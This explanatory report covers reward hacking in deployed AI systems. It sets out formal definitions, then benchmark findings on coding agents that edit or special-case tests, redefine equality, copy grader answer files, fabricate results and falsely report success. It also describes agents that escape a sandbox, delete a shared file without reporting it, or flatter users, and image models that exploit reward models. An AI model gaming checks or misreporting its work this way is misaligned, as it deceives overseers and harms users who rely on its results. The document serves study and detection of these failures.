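# Reward hacking in deployed AI agents, and how monitoring and recursive evaluation detect it

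## What is reward hacking, and how can a system already in use do it?

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system scores well on the signal used to judge it without achieving what people meant the signal to measure. Researchers also call it specification gaming. The signal may be a set of unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves correctly), a benchmark score, a user's rating or a verdict from another AI model. Each stands in for something harder to measure. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes user ratings as proxies for helpful conversation, benchmark scores as proxies for competence, and passing unit tests as a proxy for working code. Reward hacking creates a gap between the work's measured quality, which is its score, and its intended quality, which is how well it does what people wanted.

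The standard example of reward hacking is an agent described in OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). It learned the boat-racing game CoastRunners by reinforcement learning (RL), a kind of training that makes behaviour more likely when it earns a higher reward. The reward was the game's score, which players earn by hitting targets along the route, and the developers assumed that it would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent found a lagoon where it could turn in circles and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Although it caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way round the track, it scored on average 20% higher than human players.

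Goodhart's law, which comes from economics, describes the general pattern in which a measure stops measuring well once people turn it into a target. Charles Goodhart's original 1975 version, which *Embedded Agency* (2019) quotes, was that statistical regularities tend to collapse once people use them for control.

### The gap between score and objective

Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, write the gap as a subtraction. For a prompt x and an output y,

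Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y),

where r\* is the true objective, which nobody observes directly, and r̃ is the proxy reward that training uses in its place. Some gap is unavoidable, since every measurement has error. Hacking begins when optimisation shifts a system towards outputs for which r̃ is high and r\* is getting worse.

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition. A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions, and J(π) is the total reward the policy earns on average. Let J₁ be its value under the proxy and J₂ its value under the true reward. The two rewards are hackable if the available policies include a pair, π and π′, such that

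J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

A proxy reward is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ can raise the score while making the outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is unhackable.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy rewards only the attic, cleaning the attic alone scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0. The owner would prefer two clean rooms to one, so the proxy is hackable. A proxy that rewards both the attic and the bedroom is not hackable if the robot must either clean a room or leave it. It becomes hackable if the robot can act at random, because cleaning just the bedroom scores 1 and is worth 1, while cleaning the kitchen every time and the bedroom half the time scores only 0.5 but is worth 1.5.

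Skalse and colleagues prove that this is the general case. Two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies, including random ones, only if they put all policies in the same order or if one of them is constant and so ranks no policy above another. Roughly, this is because a policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each situation, so every reward function has one direction of steepest improvement. Unless the two rewards share that direction, some small change to the policy increases its value under one and decreases it under the other.

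A single misranked pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, even a pair that training would be very unlikely to reach, so this result does not prove that every practical score will fail. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict" and warn that a hackable proxy is far from certain to produce hacking.

*Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, meaning ordinary behaviour before optimisation. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under that policy, and optimising it must leave the true reward lower than the base policy's. The correlation requirement reflects how people choose proxies; a traffic engineer might choose average speed because, when people drive normally, higher speeds go with shorter commutes. It also excludes proxies that make no sense, such as the true reward with its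 sign reversed. The comparison with the base policy keeps merely mediocre results from counting as hacks.

But under a threshold on the average, a coding agent that fakes one task in twenty may not count as reward hacking if it does the other nineteen much better than its predecessor, because its average has gone up. Counting hacks therefore requires judging each run separately. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, counts a run as a hack if the agent hard-codes an answer (writes in the expected output without computing it) or modifies the test files, even when the submitted solution is correct. Rates from studies that use different rules are not directly comparable.

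### Honest failures, bugs and deception

An agent that tries to solve a task and gets a low score has simply failed, but a failure with a high score is harder to classify. *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark of long programming tasks, compares agents' scores on tests they can see with their scores on held-out tests, which they never see. One generated program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the held-out ones, which is hacking on any definition. Most of the gap between the two scores came from more ordinary failures. On a database task, for example, agents often wrote separate code for each type of query, and the program broke when a query combined types. *SpecBench* includes such failures in its "reward hacking gap" but acknowledges that they are not deliberate exploits, so the gap is better read as an upper bound on deliberate cheating in those tasks than as a count of it.

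It is sometimes unclear whether a model is reward hacking. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by METR, an organisation that tests advanced models, describes a task that allowed only a few programming operations. Models often used forbidden ones and scored very well. METR could not determine whether they had learned to break the rule for a higher score or had forgotten it, and left the task out of its count of reward hacking. In another task, agents wrote code to read an answer file that did not exist. METR counted those attempts because hacking during training might have instilled the behaviour.

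A bug is a defect in the software, while a hack is something an agent does, often with the help of a bug. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, accordingly lists reward hacking separately from simulator bugs and evaluation bugs in its table of common failures. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) sorts hacks into those that exploit a badly chosen reward and those that exploit glitches or missing constraints in the environment, though it notes that the boundary is fuzzy. The type of hack determines whether developers need to rewrite the reward or patch the environment. Gomez points to benchmark evidence that coding agents hack mostly where the test is defective, for instance where a checker rejects valid solutions. An agent in that position can report the defect, give up or force a pass, and only forcing a pass counts as a hack.

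A system can hack its reward without knowing that its method is unwanted and without hiding it, so a misleading score is not enough to show deception. The boat agent had no concept of a race and could not have known that it was cheating. Current language models often can. When METR asked o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, to write a fast program for a graphics chip, the model planned to fetch the answer that the grader had already computed. METR then asked it ten times whether this plan adhered to the user's intention, and it answered "no" every time. Yet the same model described its methods openly in its output, which suggests that it was not trying to deceive anyone. In late 2025, NIST, the US standards agency, wrote that a solution that violates the evaluator's intent undermines the validity of a measurement, whatever the model intended.

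### Where a deployed system meets a score

The boat agent hacked its reward during training. A model that people already use has usually finished training, but it can still hack rewards because evaluation signals affect it in four ways: through habits from training, checks that it can rerun during a task, software that selects among its outputs by score, and user ratings that shape its next version.

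A model can learn reward-hacking habits in training, before it is deployed. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that, when ChatGPT is trained, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and an update makes the higher-rated responses more likely. The rating can come from a reward model, which has learned to predict human ratings; from a judge, an AI model that scores or compares outputs, often against a written list of criteria called a rubric; or from a program such as a unit test. Wang and colleagues find a weakness in each. Reward models reduce many human values to one number, and training can then reinforce easily produced features that correlate with those values, such as an authoritative tone. Judges pass on their own blind spots to the model being trained. Programs check only the final answer and ignore how the model reached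 it.

METR notes that the models it tests receive no reward for their scores. Their cheating is therefore evidence of a habit, presumably one that was rewarded in training environments that resembled the tests. This is a plausible inference from their behaviour. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) documents a full path from reward to product. It reports that the reward signal for an optional "Nerdy" personality tended to favour answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins, although nobody had asked for them. The signal had this effect in 76.2% of the datasets the company audited. The Nerdy option produced only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the goblin mentions in them. During training, mentions of the creatures also increased in samples without the Nerdy prompt, at nearly the same relative rate. Developers then reused model outputs as training examples, which could spread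 the habit further.

Checks within a task can influence an agent without any training or change to the model's weights. A coding agent runs the tests, reads which ones failed, edits its code and runs them again. *Truthgate* (2026), a study of coding agents on impossible tasks, allows three submissions with test feedback. Each result influences the next attempt, and an agent that cannot pass honestly has both a reason and a chance to look for another way. The chance is greatest where the agent can write to the files used to judge it. SWE-bench, a widely used benchmark of software repairs, runs its tests on the repository the agent leaves behind, and *Truthgate* points out that a hacking agent controls that repository.

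Selection can produce the same result without any learning. Many systems generate several answers, images or prompts and keep the one with the highest score. In a made-up example, each candidate's score is its quality plus an error, and the two are independent and standard normal (average 0, standard deviation 1). The score then has a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. The largest of 100 standard normal draws averages about 2.5, so the highest score among 100 candidates averages about 2.5 × 1.41 ≈ 3.5. Quality and error contribute equally to the score, so on average only half of that, about 1.8, is quality. The score therefore overstates the winner's quality, although the winner is still far better than a random candidate, whose average quality is 0.

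Now suppose 1% of candidates contain an exploit that adds 10 points to the score and nothing to the quality. The chance that at least one of 100 candidates has it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 63%. A candidate with the exploit scores around 10, against about 3.5 for the best candidate without it, so it almost always wins, and its quality is close to that of a random draw. On average, the winning score rises from 3.5 to about 7.9, while the winner's quality falls from 1.8 to about 0.8. Choosing from only ten candidates would have given a much lower score but a higher quality, about 1.0.

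*Embedded Agency* calls the two halves of this example regressional and extremal Goodhart. Regressional Goodhart is the disappointment that follows from selecting on an imperfect measure, like drafting basketball players on height alone. Extremal Goodhart is the more severe failure that occurs when optimisation reaches unusual cases where the old correlation no longer holds. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same sum of goal and error and finds only a very weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. When very large errors are common enough relative to very large values of the goal, a higher score goes with lower quality among the top-scoring candidates. Selection can also reward a harmless-looking correlate of quality. If informative answers tend to be long, a reward model may learn to use length as a cue, and as *Scaling Laws for Reward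 Model Overoptimization* (2022) explains, picking by its score then yields longer answers that are no better.

User ratings act more slowly, by shaping the next version of the model. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. Among other changes, the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery, and that user feedback had probably amplified the shift. Before the release, offline tests generally looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the model, but some expert testers felt that something was slightly off. OpenAI went ahead on the basis of the test and trial results, and began to withdraw the update three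 days after releasing it.

Cursor, which makes a coding tool, runs this process far faster. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company turns users' responses to its Composer model into rewards and ships a retrained version as often as every five hours. The developers had been discarding examples with an invalid tool call (a malformed request to read a file or run a command), so Composer learned to avoid negative rewards by deliberately making a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it wasn't penalized for code it didn't write. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is harder to get away with in this setting, since real users trying to get work done are less forgiving than a benchmark. That seems right for broken code but is less convincing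 for flattery, which ChatGPT's trial users appear to have enjoyed.

### Loops, anchors and monitors

Rerunning tests and retraining on ratings are both closed feedback loops, which score outputs and use the scores to decide the next output, prompt or training step. One cycle can take seconds in a coding session or five hours at Cursor. People build these loops because they improve the work when the score is accurate, but if the score is flawed, each cycle gives the system another chance to find a way to raise it without improving the work.

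If an AI judge supplies the score, the judge also needs checking. In recursive evaluation, a second AI judge, or the same model on another pass, scores the first judge's verdict or reasoning. This takes few resources and is easy to repeat, but a checker with the same blind spots as the judge will approve the same mistakes.

At some point, the chain of evaluation needs to rely on human-checked labels or fixed mechanical checks that the optimised system cannot change. Held-out tests can serve this purpose, as can the mechanism in *Truthgate*, which checks coding agents against a record they cannot edit.

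A monitor is a model or program that reads an agent's trajectories, the full records of its reasoning, tool calls and results, and flags suspected misbehaviour. Many monitors read the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes before it acts or answers. Gomez treats monitoring as the established form of oversight at the leading laboratories. METR built a crude monitor by asking Claude 3.7 Sonnet to review transcripts for cheating and estimate how likely the cheating was to be intentional. The monitor raised so many false alarms that METR used it only to pick out runs for people to read. At Cursor, Jackson and colleagues found through monitoring that Composer was asking too many clarifying questions, and then changed the reward.

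## How do coding and tool-using agents cheat on their checks, and how often?

Researchers mostly describe four ways that coding agents pass a check without doing the work: special-casing the visible tests, altering the check, finding a stored answer, and reporting success on work they never did.

### The kinds of cheating

An agent special-cases a test by writing code that recognises the test's inputs and returns the expected outputs without solving the general problem. One agent in *SpecBench* built a 2,900-line "compiler" that was really a lookup table of memorised test inputs. Special-casing can be hard to distinguish from honest approximation. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) describes "heuristic" programs that solve small inputs properly but return a fixed guess, such as zero, for all large ones. If the guess is usually right, the program may pass every test. Gabor and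 colleagues class this as misaligned behaviour but not as reward hacking, and allow that it may be the best effort of an agent that could not solve the problem.

Some agents cheat by altering the check instead of improving their work. In *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) found that some agents edited test files despite explicit instructions not to. Others obeyed that instruction but redefined "equal" in their own code so that every comparison with the expected answer succeeded. A changed test file does not prove a hack, though. In six *EvilGenie* runs, Google's coding agent deleted the test script, apparently because it had learned in training to clean up after itself, and its solution was correct every time.

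Agents sometimes cheat by finding the answers instead of working them out. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave agents a large service log and asked for the records that matched certain conditions. An honest agent needed about eight tool calls to filter the log. OpenAI's o3 needed only two, because it found an index that the grader used in the task folder and copied the answers from it. Rogero cites an Anthropic analysis in which Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out that it was being tested on the BrowseComp benchmark and searched online for the answer key. Anthropic documented two successful attempts and sixteen failures.

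The remaining kind of cheating is false reporting. In one of Thaman's tasks, an agent must complete a five-step machine-learning project that ends with a trained model and a file of accuracy figures. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model, read the checking script and inferred that it never opened the model file. It then made up plausible figures and submitted them with an empty model file. In its reasoning, it described this as "prioritizing producing a valid submission given time constraints". Agents also do this outside tests. Rogero reports that the research organisation Transluce found agents overstating their success in coding sessions with real users.

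Of the exploits Thaman recorded, 31% involved faking or skipping steps, and 24% involved taking answers from nearby files. When a model's chain of thought was visible, it included an explicit rationale in 72% of episodes, usually presenting the shortcut as a sensible way to save effort.

Models differ in how they cheat. On one set of tasks, Zhong and colleagues found that editing tests accounted for more than 79% of the cheating by Claude models and Qwen3-Coder, an open Chinese model. OpenAI's GPT-5 and o3 spread their cheating over four methods. Making the test files read-only would therefore stop most of the cheating by the Claude models in that study, but much less of the cheating by the OpenAI models.

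### When no honest solution exists

A hack and a real solution can both pass a benchmark's tests, so Zhong and colleagues made tests that no honest solution can pass. They took short algorithmic exercises from LiveCodeBench and software repairs from SWE-bench, and had Claude Sonnet 4 rewrite the unit tests to contradict the written specification. The "one-off" version changes a single expected value, so a test might require f(2) to be 5 when the specification implies 4. The "conflicting" version requires both 4 and 5. The instructions tell the agent that the specification takes priority, so the pass rate measures how often the agent cheats.

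If an honest repair could still pass an altered test suite, honest agents would be counted as cheats. To prevent this on the SWE-bench tasks, Zhong and colleagues ran each altered suite against the known correct repair and against the unrepaired code, and discarded the alteration if either passed. This removed 8.8% of the one-off changes and 3.4% of the conflicting ones. They could not run this check on LiveCodeBench because it has no standard solutions.

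GPT-5 cheated on 76% of the one-off SWE-bench tasks and 54% of the conflicting ones, but on only 2.9% of the one-off LiveCodeBench tasks. The LiveCodeBench agents worked on a single file without tools, while the SWE-bench agents had tools and a whole repository, so either task difficulty or the range of opportunities to cheat could explain the difference.

The wording of the prompt greatly affected how often the models cheated on the simpler tasks. GPT-5 cheated on 92% of the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks with a loose prompt, but on 1% with a prompt that told it to stop and explain if it found a flawed test. The same change cut o3's rate from over 85% to 33%. The loosest prompt asked the agent both to follow the specification and to pass all the tests, which was contradictory on these tasks. Both models stayed above 85% when Zhong and colleagues removed the request to pass the tests, so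 obeying that request does not explain the high rates. The strict wording helped much less on the harder SWE-bench tasks, where GPT-5 cheated on 54% of the conflicting tasks with it and 66% without it.

Instructions have helped less in other studies. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks, found that prompts about validity lowered the hacking rate by only 6.2 percentage points. In a table from METR's 2025 report, reprinted by Rogero, the rate was 80% with the original prompt, 80% with "Please do not cheat" added and 95% with a request to use only methods the designer likely intended. The strict prompt in *ImpossibleBench* may have worked because, unlike these, it describes the exact conflict the agent will meet and gives it something else to do, although the tasks also differ.

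An experiment with the feedback loop supports this reading. Agents in the main *ImpossibleBench* runs could submit up to ten times and learned which tests had failed. Repeated submissions raised the average honest pass rate across all models from 80% to 83% on the original SWE-bench tasks, and the average cheating rate from 33% to 38% on the conflicting ones. An agent that stopped and objected still had to complete its remaining turns. Zhong and colleagues then let agents end the run by submitting a phrase that asked for human help. GPT-5's cheating fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%, though Claude Opus 4.1's changed much less. For the OpenAI models, much of the cheating depended on having no effective way to quit.

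Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero but lowered scores on the original, solvable tasks. Making the tests read-only restored those scores and stopped agents from editing them, but agents could still special-case the tests or redefine equality.

All these figures measure how agents behave when honesty guarantees a failing score, as happens in real work whenever someone writes a faulty test. They cannot show how often agents cheat on tasks they could have done properly.

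### When an honest solution exists

*EvilGenie* uses tasks closer to ordinary programming. Gabor and colleagues gave agents 154 hard LiveCodeBench problems, each in a folder with a blank solution file, the test cases and the script that runs them. They held back 30% of the tests, up to ten per problem. They checked for hacks with the held-out tests, a program that detected changes to the test files, and AI judges that read the final code. A person reviewed anything these methods flagged.

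The study covered three commercial coding agents as shipped: OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5, Anthropic's Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4, and Google's Gemini CLI with Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the 145 problems with sound tests, explicit hacking was rare. Codex hard-coded answers on 0.7% of them and Claude Code on 2.1%, while Gemini CLI modified the test procedure on 0.7%. Claude Code also wrote heuristic solutions for 20.7%, and a stricter definition that counted these as hacking would have raised its rate to 22.8%.

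Nine problems had unsound tests, which rejected some valid answers or broke the problem's own rules. Codex hard-coded answers to these problems four times, Claude Code three times and Gemini CLI twice. Nine problems are too few for a reliable percentage, but four of Codex's five hard-coded solutions were for these problems. This matches Gomez's point that agents hack mostly where the test is defective, and it means a few bad problems can account for most of a benchmark's hacking rate.

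The held-out tests alone detected hacks poorly. Three heuristic solutions by Claude Code passed both the visible and the held-out tests because the original test suite covered the problem badly. Some honest solutions failed a held-out test because they missed an edge case or ran too slowly. Some attempts at hard-coding were so partial that they failed even the visible tests, so checking only passing solutions would have missed them. Judges that read the code did better. On the sound problems, GPT-5 wrongly flagged one solution and missed no known hack. But the whole set had only twelve confirmed cases, and people did not check most of the solutions that the judges labeled legitimate.

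*SpecBench* relies entirely on held-out tests and applies them to much larger tasks. Its 30 tasks range from a small parser, about 1,500 lines in the reference version, to an operating-system kernel of about 110,000 lines. The visible tests exercise each feature separately, while the held-out tests combine the same features. The gap between Claude Code's visible and held-out scores was roughly 43 to 48 percentage points, depending on the search strategy used to choose which draft to refine next. In the worst tenth of runs, the gap grew by about 27 points for every tenfold increase in the reference program's length. The largest gap was 21 points on tasks under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks over 25,000 lines. Length accounts for only about a fifth of the variation (R² = 0.21).

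More time did not reliably close the gap. Additional rounds of work let agents improve the program's design, but also let them add fixes for single features that the held-out tests exposed. Because honest failures also widen the gap, these numbers mainly measure how far a passing test report can mislead a developer who cannot read 50,000 lines of code, whether or not the agent meant to cheat.

Thaman's benchmark checks for cheating directly. It runs agents through data processing, log analysis, program optimisation and file reconstruction, and records every command they run and every file they read or write. Fixed rules then search the record for six kinds of exploit, such as reading the grader's private files or faking the output of a step. A run can be correct and still contain an exploit, as when o3 copied log records. Thaman checked 50 flagged runs and 50 unflagged ones by hand, and found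 three false alarms and no missed exploits.

Hacking rates for the 13 models ranged from 0% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero, with o3 at 11.8%. Given the number of runs, the true rate for the models that scored 0% could be as high as about 1.3%. Thaman also linked the tasks into chains of up to seven steps, where each step needed the output of the one before. Hacking rose sharply at the fifth step, the first that the grader judges on data the agent cannot see. Agents can check their own results on the earlier steps.

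A harder version of each task kept the same opportunities to cheat but made the honest route longer, raising the median number of tool calls in successful honest runs from 12 to 23. All 13 models cheated more on the harder tasks. The rate for o3 rose to 19.6%, and the rates for the two Claude models that had never been caught cheating rose to 1.8% and 1.2%. Thaman acknowledges that the two Claude increases could be due to chance, but it is very unlikely that all 13 rates would rise by chance.

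Thaman then hardened the environment by randomising intermediate outputs, verifying each step, parsing submissions more strictly, protecting the grader's files and restricting file access in general. Exploits fell from 6.5% to 0.8% of runs, while the success rate barely changed (83.2% before, 82.8% after). Zhong and colleagues, by contrast, had found that hiding tests reduced agents' honest successes. The results probably differ because Thaman mostly removed files that honest agents didn't need, whereas programmers do need to see their tests. The original environment contained no planted weaknesses and followed the common practice of public benchmarks, so the fall gives some indication of how much cheating those benchmarks could prevent with little effort. It covers only the exploits that current models found, and Thaman expects diminishing returns from hardening as models find subtler ones.

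Cheating is easier to detect when researchers plant a known weakness in the task. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) builds known exploits into existing tasks so that a program can determine with certainty whether an agent used one. The shortcuts in *BAITBENCH* are also known in advance. Seven leading agents hacked in 57.1% of its runs, and often submitted results they had recognised as invalid. These results are evidence of what agents do when a shortcut is available, but they don't measure how often one is available in real work.

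### Newer models and current rates

METR's *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026 and covering February and March, has one of the highest figures for a single model. Claude Opus 4.6 tried to hack in roughly 80% of its attempts at tasks from an early version of the MirrorCode benchmark. According to Rogero's summary, it used various elaborate methods to steal the grading rubric from the testing software. The figure counts all attempts to hack, whether or not they succeeded. A month later, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on a suite of software tasks than any public model it had evaluated with the same set-up. METR concluded that the results were not a robust measure of what Sol could do. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute caught five more models cheating on cybersecurity tasks.

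In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and benchmarks, apparently to cheat on the evaluation. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI confirmed on 21 July that its agents were involved.

The most recent rates come from the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI safety company Gray Swan launched on 1 December 2026. For each of 20 models, it reports the share of runs in which an agent cheated on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the scenarios span 11 environments, with five repeats of each variant. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%, and GPT-6.2 Sol cheated in 1.1% of runs. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both cheated in 4.1%. Rates for Google's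 Gemini 4 models ranged from 8.0% to 19.5%, and those for four models with downloadable weights from 16.6% to 44.1%. The highest rates were 50.9% for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Besides tampering with a scorer, Gray Swan's definition covers reaching a goal in a way that undermines the goal and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion. Neither a search for edited tests nor held-out tests would have caught this.

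The estimates have wide intervals (1.2% to 7.8% for Opus 5.5), so the order of the models near the top of the ranking is unreliable, though the gap between 4% and 50% is solid. Gray Swan funds its public evaluations itself, under a written conflict-of-interest policy, but sells private evaluations to AI developers.

Test awareness, a model's recognition that it is being evaluated, also makes low rates harder to interpret. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that models can't memorise them from training data, but a model can still notice that a scenario looks like a test. It might then behave better than it would at work, which would make the measured rate too low. It might also behave worse, as Opus 4.6 did on BrowseComp, where recognising the benchmark was the first step towards finding the answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers an earlier model in the same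 line as GPT-6.2 Astra, warns that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings, and advises interpreting good results alongside the findings on evaluation awareness. The 0.8% rate for GPT-6.2 Astra is strong evidence about its behaviour in these 25 scenarios but weaker evidence about its behaviour in a company's own codebase.

### Why the rates differ so much

| Source | Tasks | What counts as a hack | Reported result |
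|---|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | Programming tasks that no honest agent can pass | Any pass | GPT-5: 2.9% to 76%, depending on the task set |
| Gabor and colleagues | Hard algorithm problems, nine with unsound tests | Hard-coded answers or tampered tests, confirmed by a person | Codex with GPT-5: 0.7% on sound problems, 44.4% on unsound ones |
| *SpecBench* | Large programs built from starter code | Gap between visible and held-out scores | Claude Code: about 43 to 48 points |
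| Thaman | Multi-step data, log and optimisation work | Signs of an exploit in the activity record | 0% to 13.9% across 13 models |
| *BAITBENCH* | Machine-learning tasks with planted shortcuts | A verdict that the run was a hack | 57.1% across seven agents |
| Gray Swan | Ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios | Tampering, undermining the goal or crossing a boundary | 0.8% to 62.8% across 20 models |

GPT-5's hacking rate ranges from 0.7% to 76% in this table, and is 92% under a loose prompt. The range comes from differences in the tasks, tools, instructions and definition of a hack, which all changed from one measurement to the next, rather than from the model's weights.

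The mix of tasks can change a measured cheating rate a lot, even when the agent's behaviour stays the same. Codex hard-coded answers on 5 of the 154 *EvilGenie* problems, or 3.2%. Its rate was 0.7% on sound problems and 44.4% on unsound ones, so if half of the problems had been unsound, the overall rate would have been about 23%. A team that wants to predict how often an agent will cheat in the team's own code would need to know how many of its own tests are faulty, and it can't get that number from a published benchmark.

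Comparisons within one benchmark are more reliable because every model faces the same tasks and the same definition, but they can still mislead if the benchmark detects one model's usual way of cheating better than another's. For example, a detector that flags only edited test files would have caught most of the cheating by Claude models in *ImpossibleBench* but missed much of GPT-5's.

### Do more capable models cheat more?

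Zhong and colleagues found that models with higher scores on the original tasks generally cheated more on the impossible ones, although newer Claude models cheated less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. According to Rogero's summary, Cursor's audit of benchmark runs also found more cheating among more capable models, except among GPT models. *SpecBench*, by contrast, found smaller gaps in stronger models. Gabor and colleagues found no significant trend over time across all the models they tested, but a decline among Anthropic's reasoning models.

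Part of the disagreement comes from the measures. Nearly every model in *SpecBench* passes almost all the visible tests, so the gap between its visible and held-out pass rates is close to the share of held-out tests it fails. A model that fails many held-out tests therefore has a large gap whether it cheated or could not make the parts of a large program work together. The result shows that visible test results are more misleading for weaker models, but it is poor evidence that those models are more inclined to cheat. *ImpossibleBench* is biased in the other direction because it counts only successful cheating, and a weak model may try to cheat and fail.

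Training probably affects how often a model cheats more than capability does. In Thaman's results, Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate of the 13 models (88.5%) and never cheated on the standard tasks, while o3 had the second highest (87.9%) and cheated in 11.8% of runs. Thaman also compared two DeepSeek models built on the same pretrained network. DeepSeek-V3, whose later training relied mainly on worked examples, cheated in 0.6% of runs, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which went straight from pretraining to RL, cheated in 13.9%. The comparison does not isolate RL, because the two models differ in everything that happened after pretraining. But their success rates are similar enough (77.8% and 81.2%) that capability is unlikely to explain the difference in cheating.

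Thaman reports the same pattern at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, where the model that relies more on RL and long reasoning cheats more. The Anthropic comparison is the least convincing, because Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a cheating rate of zero, came out after Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with a rate of 3.9%, and Anthropic may simply have got better at training against hacking in between.

Cheating rates depend on how hard the tasks are, which makes trends over time difficult to interpret. Suppose an agent never cheats on tasks it can solve and cheats on half of those it can't. If it solves 60% of a benchmark, it cheats on 20%. A successor with the same habit that solves 90% cheats on only 5% and looks much more honest. On a harder benchmark where the successor solves 60%, its rate returns to 20%. If the successor is also better at finding exploits and cheats on 80% of the tasks it can't solve, its rates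 are 8% on the old benchmark and 32% on the harder one.

Gabor and colleagues say they cannot rule out something like this in their own data, where hacking might have moved to harder tasks without becoming rarer. The same doubt applies to Gray Swan's figures, which fell from 14.1% for Claude Opus 5 to 4.1% for Opus 5.5. The drop could come from better training or from scenarios that have become easy for the newer model. Running both models on harder versions of the scenarios, as Thaman did, would help separate the two explanations.

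## How do image generators and editors exploit their scores?

An image generator makes a picture from a written prompt, and an image editor changes an existing picture as instructed. Most of their reward hacking happens in training, because they normally have no test file to rewrite or answer key to find. RL on an automatic score pushes the model towards whatever kind of picture the score overrates, and the model keeps making such pictures for users. There is usually no written reasoning for a monitor to read.

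### What scores an image

Most image rewards come from preference models, object detectors or multimodal judges. A preference model predicts which of two images people would choose. HPS and PickScore, two widely used ones, start from CLIP, a network that measures how well an image matches a text, and add training on people's choices. *AutoRubric-T2I* (2026) gives the usual training objective. For a prompt x, a preferred image y₁ and a rejected image y₂, training minimises the average of

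−log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The loss falls as the preferred image's score rises above the other's, for whatever reason. If people's favourites tended to be colourful, colour alone will raise the score. Careless labels make this worse. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026), a survey, describes work on video rewards in which annotators' inconsistent choices led the reward model to learn superficial shortcuts.

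An object detector such as Grounding DINO locates named objects, so it can check whether a picture contains a bird and whether the bird is above the scissors. A multimodal judge is a language model that accepts images and rates how well a picture fits its prompt. The judge is usually separate from the model it scores, but JarvisEvo, a photo editor, scores its own edits.

No automatic score can verify a picture the way a unit test verifies code. "A photo of a cow" has countless right answers, and whether the cow looks real depends on human perception. Each score uses a trained network in place of that perception. The closest thing to a unit test is text-recognition software (OCR), which compares the lettering in a picture with the words in the prompt but checks nothing else. Even the held-out check for images is either another fallible model or a panel of people.

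Optimisation can also find inputs that a trained network misjudges. *Reward Sharpness-Aware Fine-Tuning for Diffusion Models* (2026) treats image reward hacking as a form of adversarial attack, in which someone adjusts an input until a network misjudges it. A one-megapixel colour image has about three million adjustable values, so there are many ways to do this.

### Training on one reward at a time

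In *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning*, Hong, Kao and colleagues (2026) trained an open image generator, Janus-Pro, on different rewards to see how each affected its pictures. Separate runs used HPS, Grounding DINO, a multimodal judge called ORM, and HPS combined with Grounding DINO. All runs started from the same model and trained on the same prompts for about 3,000 steps. The researchers also tracked scores that the model was not being trained on.

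Each run mostly improved the scores closest to its own reward. Training on Grounding DINO or ORM raised that reward but lowered the scores for aesthetics and human preference. Training on HPS did the reverse, and its scores began to collapse soon after step 1,200. PickScore did not rise consistently in any run, even the HPS run. Since HPS and PickScore are both meant to predict human preference, this suggests that the model had learned to produce features that only HPS rewards, rather than pictures that people would like more.

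The images changed in ways that fit the rewards. HPS produced vivid, oversaturated colours and unrealistic scenes. The detector and ORM produced simple scenes centred on the requested objects, with less variety and realism. Combining HPS with the detector gave steadier, more moderate gains, but the colours stayed oversaturated. Under every reward, including the combination, the model drew deformities such as warped tennis rackets, duplicated limbs, and a human body merged with a bear's head.

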